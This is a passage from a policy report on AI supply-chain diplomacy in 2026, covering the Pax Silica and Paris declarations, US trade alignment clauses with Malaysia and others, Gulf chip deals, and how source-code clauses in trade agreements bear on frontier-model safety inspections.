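The ten agreed to protect "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure." *Ahead of QUAD* (2026), The Hitavada's report on the State Department's announcement, describes sensitive technologies as the goods, software, materials, knowledge and manufacturing capabilities essential to AI supply chains. These include technologies that could give a hostile buyer or thief a military advantage or undue economic leverage. Critical infrastructure covers ports, transport and logistics networks, communications, energy systems and digital platforms, as Maxwell (2026) reports in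 *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF*.

Five working groups are to turn these categories into joint work. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), they will deal with:

- innovation policy
- the adoption of advanced AI
- supply-chain cooperation
- secure industrial hubs
- technology security and resilience

Helberg told the *Financial Times* that chip designs, the machines that make chips and the ports that ship them may all be in different countries. He thinks the declaration matters because participants agreed to treat the security of all these assets as a shared responsibility. The State Department said the coalition now had "a common baseline and a path to act on it".

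Suppose thieves steal plans for a chipmaking machine from a Japanese company's office in Singapore. Japan has lost valuable technology, Singapore's police can investigate, and the United States may face a stronger Chinese chip industry. Under the declaration, all three governments should treat the theft as their problem. But Bureaucracy Times notes that the signatories left open how they would carry out their commitments. It is therefore unclear who would pay for better security, or what would happen if one government did nothing. *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the signatories also have no common list of controlled technologies and no binding joint restrictions on exports to China.

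American officials expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign within days. No public report has confirmed that they did, and on 25 November a Chinese state newspaper still referred to the United States and nine partners.

The delay is partly procedural. EU governments authorised the Commission to negotiate only on 11 November and had not finished coordinating their positions by the day of the ceremony. They also had objections, which Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported and 凤凰网 summarised. Some governments found the definitions of sensitive technology and critical infrastructure too broad and wanted objective criteria, because they feared that Washington could otherwise decide what counted as sensitive and press its partners to restrict it. They remembered that the Biden administration's short-lived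 chip rule had placed EU members in different tiers, even though they share a single market.

The EU also asked for a note saying it understood "super intelligence", the White House's preferred term, to mean artificial intelligence. EU law regulates AI under a specific definition, and a second term could create doubt about which systems an agreement covers. The final text has a footnote saying that some participants understand the term this way.

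### Two declarations in one week

Six days before the San Francisco ceremony, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris that focuses on the dangers of AI itself. The Dutch government published the text as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). This declaration is separate from the statement that Britain and the United States refused to sign in Paris in 2025.

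| | Paris, 9 November 2026 | San Francisco, 15 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, UK | Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, UAE, UK, US |
| Main dangers | Misuse of models and loss of human control | Theft of technology, economic coercion and disrupted supplies |
| Main measures | Common evaluations, independent testing, incident reports and ways to shut models down | Five working groups, more diverse suppliers and joint protection of key assets |

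Leaders in Paris accepted a "collective responsibility to protect citizens, businesses and institutions" from AI's risks, whereas governments in San Francisco accepted a shared responsibility to protect the technology and its suppliers. A perfectly secure chip factory could meet the San Francisco text's aims while supplying a developer that had never tested its models for dangerous abilities.

The Paris commitments are also more specific about how developers should behave. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. These promises also cover unreleased models, which the Council of Europe treaty mostly excludes. Governments want common standards for classifying and reporting incidents. Some European leaders want to go further. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026)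 reports that 21 countries and the European Commission called in September for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body.

Japan and the United Kingdom signed both November texts. Finland and the Netherlands, which signed in Paris, had already joined Pax Silica. The two approaches are therefore compatible, at least formally. The United States did not sign in Paris, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did.

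Cooperation could become harder when governments decide what information to share. The Paris signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations. Under the San Francisco text, "sensitive technologies" can include knowledge, which might cover a detailed account of how testers made a model write malicious code. British officials would then have to reconcile their commitment to publish findings with their commitment to protect sensitive technologies.

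Pax Silica could still reduce the risk of AI misuse if its members protected their laboratories and data centres against theft, because a thief who copied a closed model's weights could remove its safeguards. This benefit depends on how well the laboratory that owns the model controls it.

### A cargo system for Panama

The coalition's supporters often say its main advantage over earlier declarations is its practical projects. One of the most concrete is the Silicon Highway, a proposed cargo-checking system that would start in Panama. Bureaucracy Times has followed its funding.

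Panama joined Pax Silica in June 2026. On 12 August the State Department invited organisations to apply for money to build the customs system, and it closed applications on 20 August. The short deadline favoured applicants who had prepared in advance. The department planned up to three awards of up to $50 million each. It said the amount would cover the Panama trial and possible expansion to other countries.

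Suppose a company sends AI servers through Panama. It would file a digital record of the shipment with a cryptographic signature that reveals any later changes to it. Software would compare the cargo manifest, customs declaration and shipping documents, and AI would estimate the risk of a problem. Low-risk cargo from approved shippers could pass quickly, leaving officers more time to inspect suspicious containers. Panamanian law would still govern the final decision.

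Such a system could help catch smuggled chips, but officers would still have to open some containers. A signature can show that nobody has changed a record since the sender signed it, but not that the sender described the contents truthfully. The approved list creates another problem, because a small company that the software wrongly marked as risky could lose customers before anyone corrected the mistake. The department's guidance covers technical standards and conflicts of interest but leaves several of these safeguards unsettled.

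The programme's funding is also uncertain. The public notice lists estimated total funding of $0, although the department had described a commitment of up to $50 million. The discrepancy may be clerical. By 17 November, three months after applications closed, Bureaucracy Times could not verify that anyone had received an award or that work had begun, though an award could exist without appearing in public records.

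In March the State Department announced that it intended to allocate $250 million in foreign aid to minerals, manufacturing and chip infrastructure under Pax Silica. It also hoped to attract private investors and state-owned investment funds. Public records do not show how much of this money Congress has approved or the department has spent. One advanced chip factory can cost more than $20 billion, so the effect of even the full $250 million would depend heavily on outside investors. A Senate committee has asked the department for a strategy that covers Pax Silica, but Congress has not enacted that request into law.

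### Opposition in the Philippines

The Philippine government has agreed to develop an industrial hub for the coalition in New Clark City, about two hours from Manila. The hub would combine manufacturing with data centres on an area the size of roughly 3,000 football fields. The government estimates that it could use up to 90 million litres of water a day, enough for 600,000 people using 150 litres each.

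More than 70 organisations have formed a Network Opposed to Pax Silica. Maxwell, drawing on reporting by *The New York Times*, writes that farmers, students and activists fear water and electricity shortages and the displacement of hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people. Protesters gathered outside the US embassy in Manila in August, and tens of thousands had joined protests by November.

These protests point to a harm that the coalition's declarations barely address. A new factory can make the supply chain safer for all members, while the people who live nearby lose land and water. Governments that describe security as a shared responsibility have not yet said how they would share this harm. Local opposition also puts the supply chain at risk, because if the Philippine government has to delay or shrink a hub, its partners would depend on their existing suppliers for longer.

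### Weighing the criticisms

Bean lists four common complaints about Pax Silica: it is non-binding, unfocused, too centred on the United States and inconsistent in its membership. Bean still considers it the best placed of the groups working on these problems.

Pax Silica's lack of legal force helped it grow from seven signatories to 25 in about eight months, while the Council of Europe's treaty had one ratification two years after opening for signature. But joining required little of members, and only ten of the 25 are known to have taken the next step in San Francisco. It would be better evidence of commitment if two members financed the same refinery, or if one blocked an investment because another had warned it.

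Canada and Mexico have not joined Pax Silica, though both are neighbours and major trading partners of the United States. The San Francisco list includes the countries that lead in chip design and memory production, but not Taiwan or the Netherlands. The other countries depend on Taiwan for advanced chips and on the Netherlands for the machines that make them, so the shared responsibility does not yet cover two of the tightest bottlenecks in the supply chain.

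The United States needs its partners, as defenders of Pax Silica point out when critics say Washington dominates it. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* adds Japan's specialty chemicals to the list of foreign supplies that American laboratories need. But a country can be indispensable and still have little say. On the day Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration, the US Commerce Department announced a rule requiring licences for advanced chips sent there, so membership evidently does not protect a partner from American export controls. The United States has also sought firmer promises from some partners in bilateral technology deals.

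### China's response

China's foreign ministry criticised exclusive "small circles" the day after the San Francisco ceremony. Its spokeswoman, whom 金融界's *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》* (2026) names as Mao Ning, also called AI the common wealth of humanity and objected to dividing the field along ideological lines.

The state-run Science and Technology Daily was blunter. Its article *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* accused the signatories of "politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain" and predicted that excluding China would raise costs, slow innovation and drive away their companies' customers. Earlier, when the EU joined, Ding Chun of Fudan University told Tao that Europe might have to buy more American technology and accept American rules that apply outside the United States.

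The warning about costs is reasonable, because ASML and Tokyo Electron earn much of their revenue in China, and new refineries elsewhere would have to compete with cheaper Chinese ones. But the declarations do not forbid trade with China, so the cost depends on what each government does next. Beijing's mineral controls, which it has suspended only for short periods, have also given its customers a reason to pay more for alternatives.

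## Bilateral deals that tie trade terms to technology policy

Pax Silica requires little of its members, so the United States has sought firmer promises from individual partners. It offers them lower tariffs, AI chips or investment by American companies. In return, a partner promises to invest in the United States, buy American technology or follow American policy on economic security.

American tariff proposals from November 2026 give a rough idea of what a trade deal with Washington is worth. Vietnamese goods would face a 20% tariff with a deal and 35% if talks fail, and Indian goods 17% and 25%, according to The Korea Times' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026). A deal would therefore lower the tariff by 15 percentage points for Vietnam and 8 for India, not counting what either government promises in return.

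### How Malaysia's alignment clause works

President Trump and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed a trade agreement in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. Malaysia would cut duties on American goods, and the United States would charge a 19% tariff on Malaysian goods, down from an earlier 25%. Most of the agreement's 482 pages deal with tariffs, according to Khazanah Research Institute's *Malaysia's Trump Tariff Deal Part II*, but a few short articles deal with security and technology.

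The alignment clause is Article 5.1. It has four steps in the text published as The American Presidency Project's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025):

1. The United States restricts imports of a good or service from a third country, and considers the restriction relevant to its own economic or national security.
2. It notifies Malaysia, although the text says only that it "intends" to.
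3. Malaysia "shall adopt or maintain a measure with equivalent restrictive effect", or agree with the United States on a timetable.
4. Malaysia's measure must address "a shared economic or national security concern".

Suppose the United States bans Chinese-made AI servers because they might give spies hidden access. Malaysia has no say in whether the ban protects American security. It could respond with its own ban or with a tariff high enough to stop the trade. Either would force its data centres to buy more expensive servers elsewhere.

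Experts disagree about how much choice Malaysia would have. Tengku Zafrul Aziz, the minister who negotiated the agreement, said its "guardrails" meant that Malaysia would act only "if necessary" and under its own laws, according to The Nation's *Malaysia defends US trade pact dubbed ‘act of surrender’ amid sovereignty concerns*. The think tank ISIS Malaysia published an argument that the clause only sets up consultations. By contrast, *U.S. Trade Agreements with Cambodia and Malaysia Break New Ground*, from the American law firm Baker Botts, describes a "seemingly unprecedented obligation" to follow the American lead.

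The law firm's reading is closer to the text. "Shall" creates a duty, and the words "if necessary" do not appear in the clause. Malaysia's best defence would be to deny that it shares the American concern. It could also negotiate slowly over the timetable, since the clause sets no deadline. But the agreement provides no neutral judge to settle disputes. A party that thinks the other has broken a promise may "take action" under its own law, after consulting "when practicable". Malaysia's freedom to refuse or delay would therefore depend largely on how much the US government cared about a particular measure.

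Article 5.2 matters more for AI because it covers exports. Malaysia must "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" and stop its companies from selling China anything that American companies may not sell there. In return, the United States "may" take this cooperation into account when it applies its own export controls, but is not required to. Malaysia had already begun requiring permits for re-exports of American AI chips in July 2025. The American chip rule of November 2026 still requires licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia.

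Malaysia must also consult the United States before it signs a digital trade agreement that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests". The article on digital agreements sets no penalty if Malaysia signs anyway. Article 5.3, which covers bilateral free-trade and preferential economic agreements, lets the United States end its agreement with Malaysia and bring back the 24% tariff it announced in April 2025 if talks fail. A Malaysian deal with China that covered only data rules might escape this penalty, while one that also cut tariffs probably would not. The difference may not matter much, since either party can leave the US–Malaysia agreement for any reason with 180 days' notice.

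### What happened after the Supreme Court ruling

Trump had imposed the tariffs behind the agreement under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law. On 20 February 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled that this law does not let a president impose tariffs. The ruling removed the legal instrument the entire agreement rested on, according to Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States*. It also disabled the penalty in Article 5.3, because the April 2025 tariff relied on the same law.

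Malaysia's new trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, declared the agreement "null and void" on 15 March. The government retracted the statement the next day and confirmed it again on 17 March, according to CSIS's *The Latest on Southeast Asia*. But RANE's *Kuala Lumpur Declares Trade Deal Null and Void* (2026) notes that neither country had sent the other a written notice of termination. By July, Johari was promising to consult members of parliament before deciding on ratification, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026). This suggests that the agreement still existed.

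As of late 2026, both leaders have signed the agreement and neither country has formally ended it, but there are no reports that it has entered into force. Five opposition MPs have challenged it in a Malaysian court.

The United States has been rebuilding its tariffs under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets it penalise unfair trade practices after an investigation. In July it set a 10% duty on Malaysian goods because Malaysia had failed to ban imports made with forced labour. This was the lowest such rate in Southeast Asia, according to The Star's *Malaysia faces 10% duty under US’s new Section 301 tariffs* (2026). Yusof (2026) explains in *Why Malaysia’s 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived* that the low rate depends on promised labour reforms. The October agreement contains such a promise, so it may have helped Malaysia even though it was not in force.

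In November the United States proposed a second duty, for producing more than the market needs, capped at 18% for Malaysia. Johari warned that the total could reach 28% (Free Malaysia Today, *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%, says Johari*, 2026). This may be a worst case, because the administration has said the new duties would generally respect the limits in trade deals and would not be added to certain other recent duties (Stevenson, *List of Countries Hit By New Trump Tariffs*, 2026). Malaysia will negotiate until March 2027 to keep the total at or below 19% (Free Malaysia Today, *Malaysia to seek 19% US tariff ceiling in talks until March 2027*, 2026).

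Malaysia is now claiming the main benefit of an agreement that its minister said in March was no longer in effect. Its legal claim is weak even if the agreement is still in effect, because under Article 7.4 nothing in the agreement prevents either party from adding tariffs "to remedy unfair trade practices", which is the purpose of Section 301.

### Eight versions of the clause

*Comparing the Economic and National Security Provisions* (2026), on the trade law site IELP Blog, sets Malaysia's clause beside seven others. All eight call for the partner to act when the United States restricts trade, and all allow it some discretion, though the wording differs.

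| Partner | What it must adopt | What leaves it room |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | A measure of equivalent effect | It can agree a timetable instead |
| Indonesia | A measure of equivalent effect | Both parties must identify the concern |
| Taiwan | A measure of equivalent effect | Both sides must agree which territory to target |
| Guatemala | A measure of equivalent effect | The measure must fit its own laws |
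| El Salvador | A measure of equivalent effect | It decides which measures are appropriate |
| Cambodia | A similar measure | The measure must not infringe its sovereign interests |
| Argentina | A measure of similar effect | It acts only "when appropriate" |
| Bangladesh | A complementary measure | Consultations come first |

Argentina appears to have the most freedom, since it could say that a measure was never appropriate. Taiwan also has some freedom in one respect, because it can refuse to name China as a target. IELP Blog asks whether all these wordings have the same effect and leave each government free to decide for itself. That may be true in law, but a small country that relies on the American market would find it hard to refuse a direct request.

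### Technology deals with Britain, Japan and South Korea

The United States makes looser agreements with its allies. It signed a Technology Prosperity Deal with Britain in September 2025 and similar ones with Japan and South Korea the next month. All three are memoranda without legal force, in which the countries promise joint research, support for AI exports and cooperation between their AI safety institutes.

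Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and other companies promised to invest £31 billion in Britain alongside its Technology Prosperity Deal with the United States, mostly in AI infrastructure. Michael Kratsios, quoted in the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025), said the United States was "exporting its world-class tech stack". *U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025), by the law firm Hogan Lovells, suggests that the plans for common standards and security rules have a further aim, as they could help both countries outpace China and limit Chinese companies' opportunities in their markets.

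The United States suspended the British deal after three months over concerns about British digital regulation and food standards, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US pauses US$40bil technology deal with Britain* (2025). Food standards, though unrelated to AI, mattered because the memorandum was to take effect only alongside progress on a wider trade deal. Talks restarted in February 2026 but remain stalled over Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules, according to Kirkwood's *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (2026). In October, Microsoft confirmed that it had left a data-centre deal with the British start-up Nscale, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026). The British government has little power to hold companies to such promises.

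**Japan and South Korea** made their large financial promises in separate trade deals, which lowered American tariffs on most of their goods, including cars, to 15%. Japan promised $550 billion of investment in the United States by 19 January 2029, the last full day of Trump's term. The American president chooses the projects, and the United States can raise tariffs if Japan declines to pay for one. The first three projects, announced in February 2026, came to about $36 billion, or 7% of the promised amount. Most of that was for a gas power plant in Ohio.

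South Korea promised $350 billion, of which $150 billion is for shipbuilding. It will pay the other $200 billion in cash, at no more than $20 billion a year, so the payments would take at least ten years and continue under later presidents. In January 2026 Trump threatened to raise the tariff on South Korean goods to 25% because the country's parliament had not yet approved the necessary law.

### Chips for the Gulf

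The Gulf states mainly wanted chips. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) agreed on an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually draw five gigawatts of power, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. The UAE promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. It had already announced that it would invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, a figure that covers much more than AI. In November 2025 Saudi Arabia raised its own investment promise to almost $1 trillion.

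The conditions are about security. The UAE agreed to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to prevent chips from reaching other countries. The Emirati AI company G42 had made a similar bargain, in which it agreed to remove Huawei equipment and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. The UAE's government had hoped for many more, and officials had discussed up to 500,000 chips a year for the country. The Abu Dhabi campus's first 200 megawatts, or 4% of its planned power, were due in 2026.

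These conditions could keep chips and model weights away from China, but they do not require anyone to test models trained in the Gulf for dangerous abilities.

### Exporting complete AI systems

In July 2025, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages that include chips, data-centre equipment, models, cybersecurity and applications. A foreign government could buy a working system for its hospitals, for instance, without combining products from many suppliers. The US government can support approved packages with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help.

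The order sets no total for sales or loans. It requires packages to follow American export controls and to protect models and systems, but does not mention tests for dangerous abilities. The department opened the programme in October 2025 by asking industry how it should work. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Kratsios offered to include partner countries' own companies in the packages, which could make them more attractive to governments that fear dependence.

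### What China offers

China tends to offer technology without a written alignment clause, so a partner can usually accept its offers without promising to restrict American goods. Chinese companies sell cheaper equipment, Chinese developers give away many of their best models, and the government offers training and loans.

Malaysia has received offers from both the United States and China. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a national AI system that would run on 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, but the government withdrew the announcement within days, after it drew attention in Washington. In October Malaysia signed its agreement with the United States. Two days later, Malaysia and its neighbours in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) signed an upgraded trade agreement with China that covers the digital economy. China's commerce ministry later expressed "grave concerns"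 about the American deal. In November 2026 Johari spoke to reporters about American tariffs just after attending a ceremony for a local assembly plant of the Chinese carmaker BYD, Free Malaysia Today reported.

Chinese technology can still come with obligations. A country that builds its public services on Huawei equipment will depend on the company for repairs and upgrades. China's draft export controls would also let the commerce ministry decide which foreign servers may run China's most capable closed models, with extra help for WAICO members. That help would reward political membership, even if it isn't described as a reward in any agreement.

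### How the EU uses its market

The EU's main asset is access to its market of about 450 million people. Any company that sells AI there must follow the AI Act, wherever it is based. The EU also lets personal data flow freely to countries whose privacy laws it considers equivalent to its own, including Japan and South Korea, which both accepted extra protections for European data to qualify. Like the United States, the EU ties economic benefits to alignment with its rules, but those rules are already published, whereas partners that accept the American clauses agree to match future US decisions.

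The EU has also made concessions to the United States. In a joint statement in August 2025, it said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to adopt technology security requirements "in line with those of the United States". The United States would try to make chip exports easier once those requirements were in place. The statement is not legally binding. Since December 2023, the EU has had a law that allows it to retaliate when a country uses trade threats to change European policy. Its members have been reluctant to use this law against the United States, which protects them militarily and is a major customer.

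### Why governments sign

Malaysia's strongest reason for signing was the size of the American market. Its exports there were worth RM200 billion (about $45 billion) in 2024, according to The Nation. A tariff cut from 25% to 19% matters to a factory with thin margins. The government also hoped to benefit from moving first, and Johari now argues that Malaysia "should retain the benefit of being among the first nations to sign", according to Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026).

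That benefit is hard to see in the latest American proposals. Malaysia's rate is capped at 18%, the same as Thailand's, although Thailand was still negotiating when Malaysia signed. Malaysia's trade with the United States also grew by 10.1% in the first four months of 2026 without a ratified agreement, according to The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026). CSIS notes that rising exports across the region make governments less willing to offer major concessions.

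Other partners wanted different things. Japan and South Korea needed relief for their carmakers and also rely on American troops for defence. The Gulf states want an industry that can outlast oil, and only the United States could supply chips as good in such numbers. Britain hoped for data centres and jobs. If any of them refused, the United States could also raise tariffs or withhold chips.

### Do the deals breach equal treatment?

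The tariffs are hard to reconcile with the most-favoured-nation rule. Under the November proposals, the United States would charge 10% on goods from Singapore and 18% on the same goods from Malaysia. WTO members may favour each other within a free-trade area only if they remove duties on substantially all the trade between them. An agreement that leaves a 19% tariff on most Malaysian exports is unlikely to qualify.

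Malaysia would face the same problem with the duties it cuts only for American goods. *The ART of Rescuing an Unintended Trade Deal While Safeguarding Malaysia's Multilateralism*, an economic analysis on the Singapore-based site Fulcrum, argues that Malaysia would be better off extending the same terms to every country. This would satisfy the rule and give Malaysian consumers cheaper imports, though Malaysia would have less to offer in its next negotiation. The United States secured equal treatment for itself in services through Article 2.7, which automatically gives it any commitment Malaysia makes to another country, except those made under ASEAN's own agreements.

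The alignment clause could create a more serious legal risk. If Malaysia copied an American ban on Chinese servers, China could bring a WTO case against Malaysia. To use the security exception, Malaysia would have to show that the servers threatened Malaysia and not just the United States. The words "shared concern" would help, but a panel would want Malaysia to explain the concern. Malaysia and China have both joined the group that arbitrates WTO appeals, so Malaysia could face a binding ruling against it. The United States has not joined, so it could still block a ruling against itself.

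The technology memoranda with Britain, Japan and South Korea raise fewer problems, because joint research and private investment are not trade preferences. But the most-favoured-nation rule covers exports as well as imports, so easier chip licences for the UAE than for Brazil would need the security exception too.

### Do they last beyond one government?

These deals have a poor record so far. The Malaysian agreement lost its legal basis within four months, and the United States suspended the British memorandum after three months. American presidents have made these deals without a vote in Congress, so a successor could abandon them as easily as they were made. The Gulf deals became possible only because the Trump administration dropped the Biden administration's limits on chip sales in May 2025. The British prime minister and the Malaysian trade minister who agreed their countries' deals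 have also both been replaced since.

Washington has also weakened its partners' reasons to comply by investigating them again after they signed. The November tariff proposals cover five of the eight partners with alignment clauses (Malaysia, Indonesia, Taiwan, Cambodia and Bangladesh), as well as Japan, South Korea and the EU. In *USTR’s Overcapacity Findings*, CSIS analyst Gundermann (2026) argues that the tariffs would hurt American efforts to reduce global excess capacity, which the alignment clauses were meant to support. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, replies that the proposed caps comply with the deals.

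Some effects of these deals will probably outlast the agreements themselves. A data centre in Abu Dhabi built around American chips would be expensive to convert to Chinese ones, and its engineers will have learned to use American software. Malaysia can keep its chip permits whether or not it ratifies the agreement.

### Could safety terms be attached?

The Malaysian agreement shows that trade deals can carry conditions on matters other than trade. Malaysia promised to ban imports made with forced labour and to enforce its environmental laws, and the United States has linked a tariff rate to the labour promise. A safety term could work the same way, for example by letting a partner country get chip licences more easily if it required independent tests of any frontier model trained in that country's data centres. The Gulf licences already include reporting requirements, and the Commerce Department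 could add test results to them.

Such a term would be most useful in countries that host a lot of compute but have few rules on AI. It would do less to reduce the greatest risks, because most frontier developers are American and the alignment clauses bind only the partner. A partner government might reasonably ask why it should test models that the United States tests only voluntarily. The current US administration is also unlikely to propose such a term, since it has used these deals to discourage regulation abroad.

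Partners could ask for safety terms themselves, and those with something the United States needs would have the best chance of getting them. The Netherlands could ask for them when Washington next wants tighter limits on chipmaking machines, and South Korea during talks on memory chips. They would need more precise wording than Britain obtained. Britain's memorandum promised closer cooperation between the British and American AI institutes, but a year later the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers.

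## Rules on source code and recommendation algorithms

Some trade agreements in force limit what safety inspectors may demand to see. Their source-code clauses restrict a government's power to require access to software code, the instructions programmers write for a computer. Companies guard their code because a competitor could use it to copy the product. Governments wrote these clauses to stop each other from making foreign firms hand over code in return for market access. In 2014, for example, Chinese banking regulators told suppliers of computer equipment to submit their source code. China suspended the demand the next year after foreign companies and governments protested.

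Negotiators drafted the best-known clauses before today's frontier models existed, so it is uncertain how they apply to AI.

### Three versions of the clause

The CPTPP, a trade pact whose members include Japan, Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom, has the simplest rule on source code. Article 14.17 of its *Electronic Commerce* chapter bars members from requiring access to a foreign company's source code as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software. The rule covers only mass-market software and excludes software used for critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. A member may order a company to change its code to comply with the law, but the article does not expressly let a regulator read the code.

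The US–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), in force since July 2020, protects more software but gives regulators some access. Article 19.16, in the International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* (2023), is not limited to mass-market software and also covers any "algorithm expressed in that source code". An algorithm here means a defined sequence of steps for solving a problem or obtaining a result. A regulator or court may still obtain code for a "specific" investigation or inspection if it protects the code from unauthorised disclosure.

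The EU and Singapore included a newer version of the rule in a digital trade agreement that took effect on 1 February 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-Singapore digital trade pact aims to curb data localisation demands*. Article 11, in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Agreement on digital trade* (2026), keeps the basic ban but lets regulators demand code, before or after a product goes on sale, if they are enforcing a law with a legitimate public aim. A footnote includes "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence" among these aims.

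| | CPTPP | USMCA | EU–Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the clause protects | Source code of mass-market software | Source code of any software, and algorithms expressed in it | Source code of any software |
| When a regulator may see it | No exception in the clause | For a specific investigation, inspection or similar step | Before or after sale, to enforce the law |
| Private assessors | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Allowed if the government has delegated powers to them |

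### Would the clauses block an inspection?

Suppose Canada requires every developer of a frontier model to give government inspectors access before release. An American developer refuses to show its code, and the United States brings a case under the USMCA. Canada's rule clearly makes access a condition for distributing the software, so the outcome would depend on what the inspectors want to see and why.

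Canada's inspectors might ask for the model's weights. None of the three agreements defines source code, but the term ordinarily means text that people write, whereas a model learns its weights in training. The USMCA's definition of an algorithm might cover weights, because they largely determine the steps by which a model reaches an answer. However, the clause protects only algorithms expressed in source code, and developers store weights separately. Canada would therefore probably win a dispute over weights. Its case would be even stronger if its inspectors only questioned the model and studied its replies, as the AI safety institutes did in their joint exercises, because that requires no access to code.

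Inspectors would need code for other purposes, such as checking how the developer filtered dangerous material out of its training data or whether a shutdown control works as described. For these, Canada would have to rely on the exception for a specific inspection. The United States could argue that a rule covering every developer is general by definition. Canada could reply that each inspection concerns one named model, and that "inspection" and "examination" do not imply that anyone suspects wrongdoing. Both readings are reasonable. Canada would be safer with a law that let an inspector order a developer, giving written reasons, to hand over a particular model's code than with one that required all developers to submit their code automatically.

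If Canada lost that argument, it could turn to the agreement's exceptions. The USMCA's article on data transfers has an exception for restrictions that serve a legitimate public policy objective. The article on source code has no such exception, and a panel might infer that the negotiators left it out on purpose. The agreement's general exceptions still allow measures necessary to protect human life or health. That test is hard to meet, because the developer's government could argue that testing the finished model would protect the public just as well.

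The USMCA's security exception would be easier to use. It lets each party take measures that it considers necessary for its essential security and, unlike the GATT's, it does not limit those measures to listed circumstances. The exception would fit an inspection for hacking or biological weapons abilities better than one for misleading advice to consumers.

Under the CPTPP, Japan could bring a similar case against Canada on behalf of a Japanese developer. The main issue would be whether a frontier model is mass-market software. A chatbot that anyone can subscribe to probably is, but a model supplied only to a few selected companies probably is not. If the clause applied, Canada would have to rely directly on the pact's exceptions. Singapore would have far less trouble with a European developer, since its agreement with the EU expressly permits inspections before sale.

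### Safety audits and forced technology transfer

Critics of the clauses think this legal uncertainty is itself harmful. *Comment to USTR on USMCA Review* (2025), by the American consumer group Public Citizen, argues that giving regulators access to code only for specific investigations allows redress only after harm has occurred. A regulator may also need the code to find grounds for an investigation. The group adds that the USMCA clause limits independent audits, which matter most in countries whose regulators have few technical staff.

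The opposing argument is that code is valuable and easy to copy once a government holds it. ITIF's *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026) lists the protection of source code and algorithms among the chapter's most important commitments. CCIA (2025), which represents large technology companies, says the digital rules have proved flexible enough for governments to change their laws, and points out that other countries have copied them in agreements that do not include the United States.

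BEUC, the European consumer federation, agrees in *Key points on EU Singapore Digital Trade Agreement* (2025) that forced disclosure tends to lead to theft of intellectual property. But it argues that companies can already rely on trade secret law, and fears that the agreement's source code clause could hinder checks under the EU's AI Act. According to EDRi's *EU adopts Digital Trade Agreement with Singapore despite warnings*, some members of the European Parliament wanted the EU's highest court to examine the clause, but Parliament approved the agreement without asking for the court's opinion.

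No trade panel appears to have ruled on a source-code clause, so neither side can point to an inspection that a panel blocked or a theft that a clause prevented. The EU–Singapore text suggests that governments can largely satisfy both sides. It would stop a ministry from demanding code to help a domestic company but let a safety regulator inspect code if it keeps the code secret. The main remaining gap is that independent researchers would need a government to delegate powers to them. The older clauses are harder to defend for AI because a regulator who must wait for a specific case could miss the period before release, when an inspection is most useful.

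### The WTO talks

The United States once led the effort to spread these clauses. Kanth (2026) writes in *MC14* that the first Trump administration pressed for e-commerce talks at the WTO in December 2017. In October 2023, the Biden administration withdrew American support for proposals on source code and data flows. Katherine Tai, the US trade representative, wanted to leave Congress room to regulate large technology companies. Ron Wyden, the Democratic senator who chaired the finance committee, called the decision a win for China.

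The other governments continued with a narrower text. The chairs' February 2024 draft, *Electronic Commerce Agreement* (2024), proposed terms they thought everyone could accept. The text negotiators settled that July has no article on source code. It deals mostly with electronic signatures, online consumer protection and similar matters, but also bans customs duties on electronic transmissions such as downloaded software.

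Participants then failed to make the agreement part of WTO law, which requires the consent of all members. At a ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, 66 members decided to go ahead without the others. China, Japan, the EU and the United Kingdom are among them, but the United States is not. The WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026) says the agreement will enter into force after 45 acceptances. The EU's acceptance counts as 27, one for each member country, so the EU and 18 others would be enough. Appeals will go to arbitration, so a losing party cannot block a ruling by appealing.

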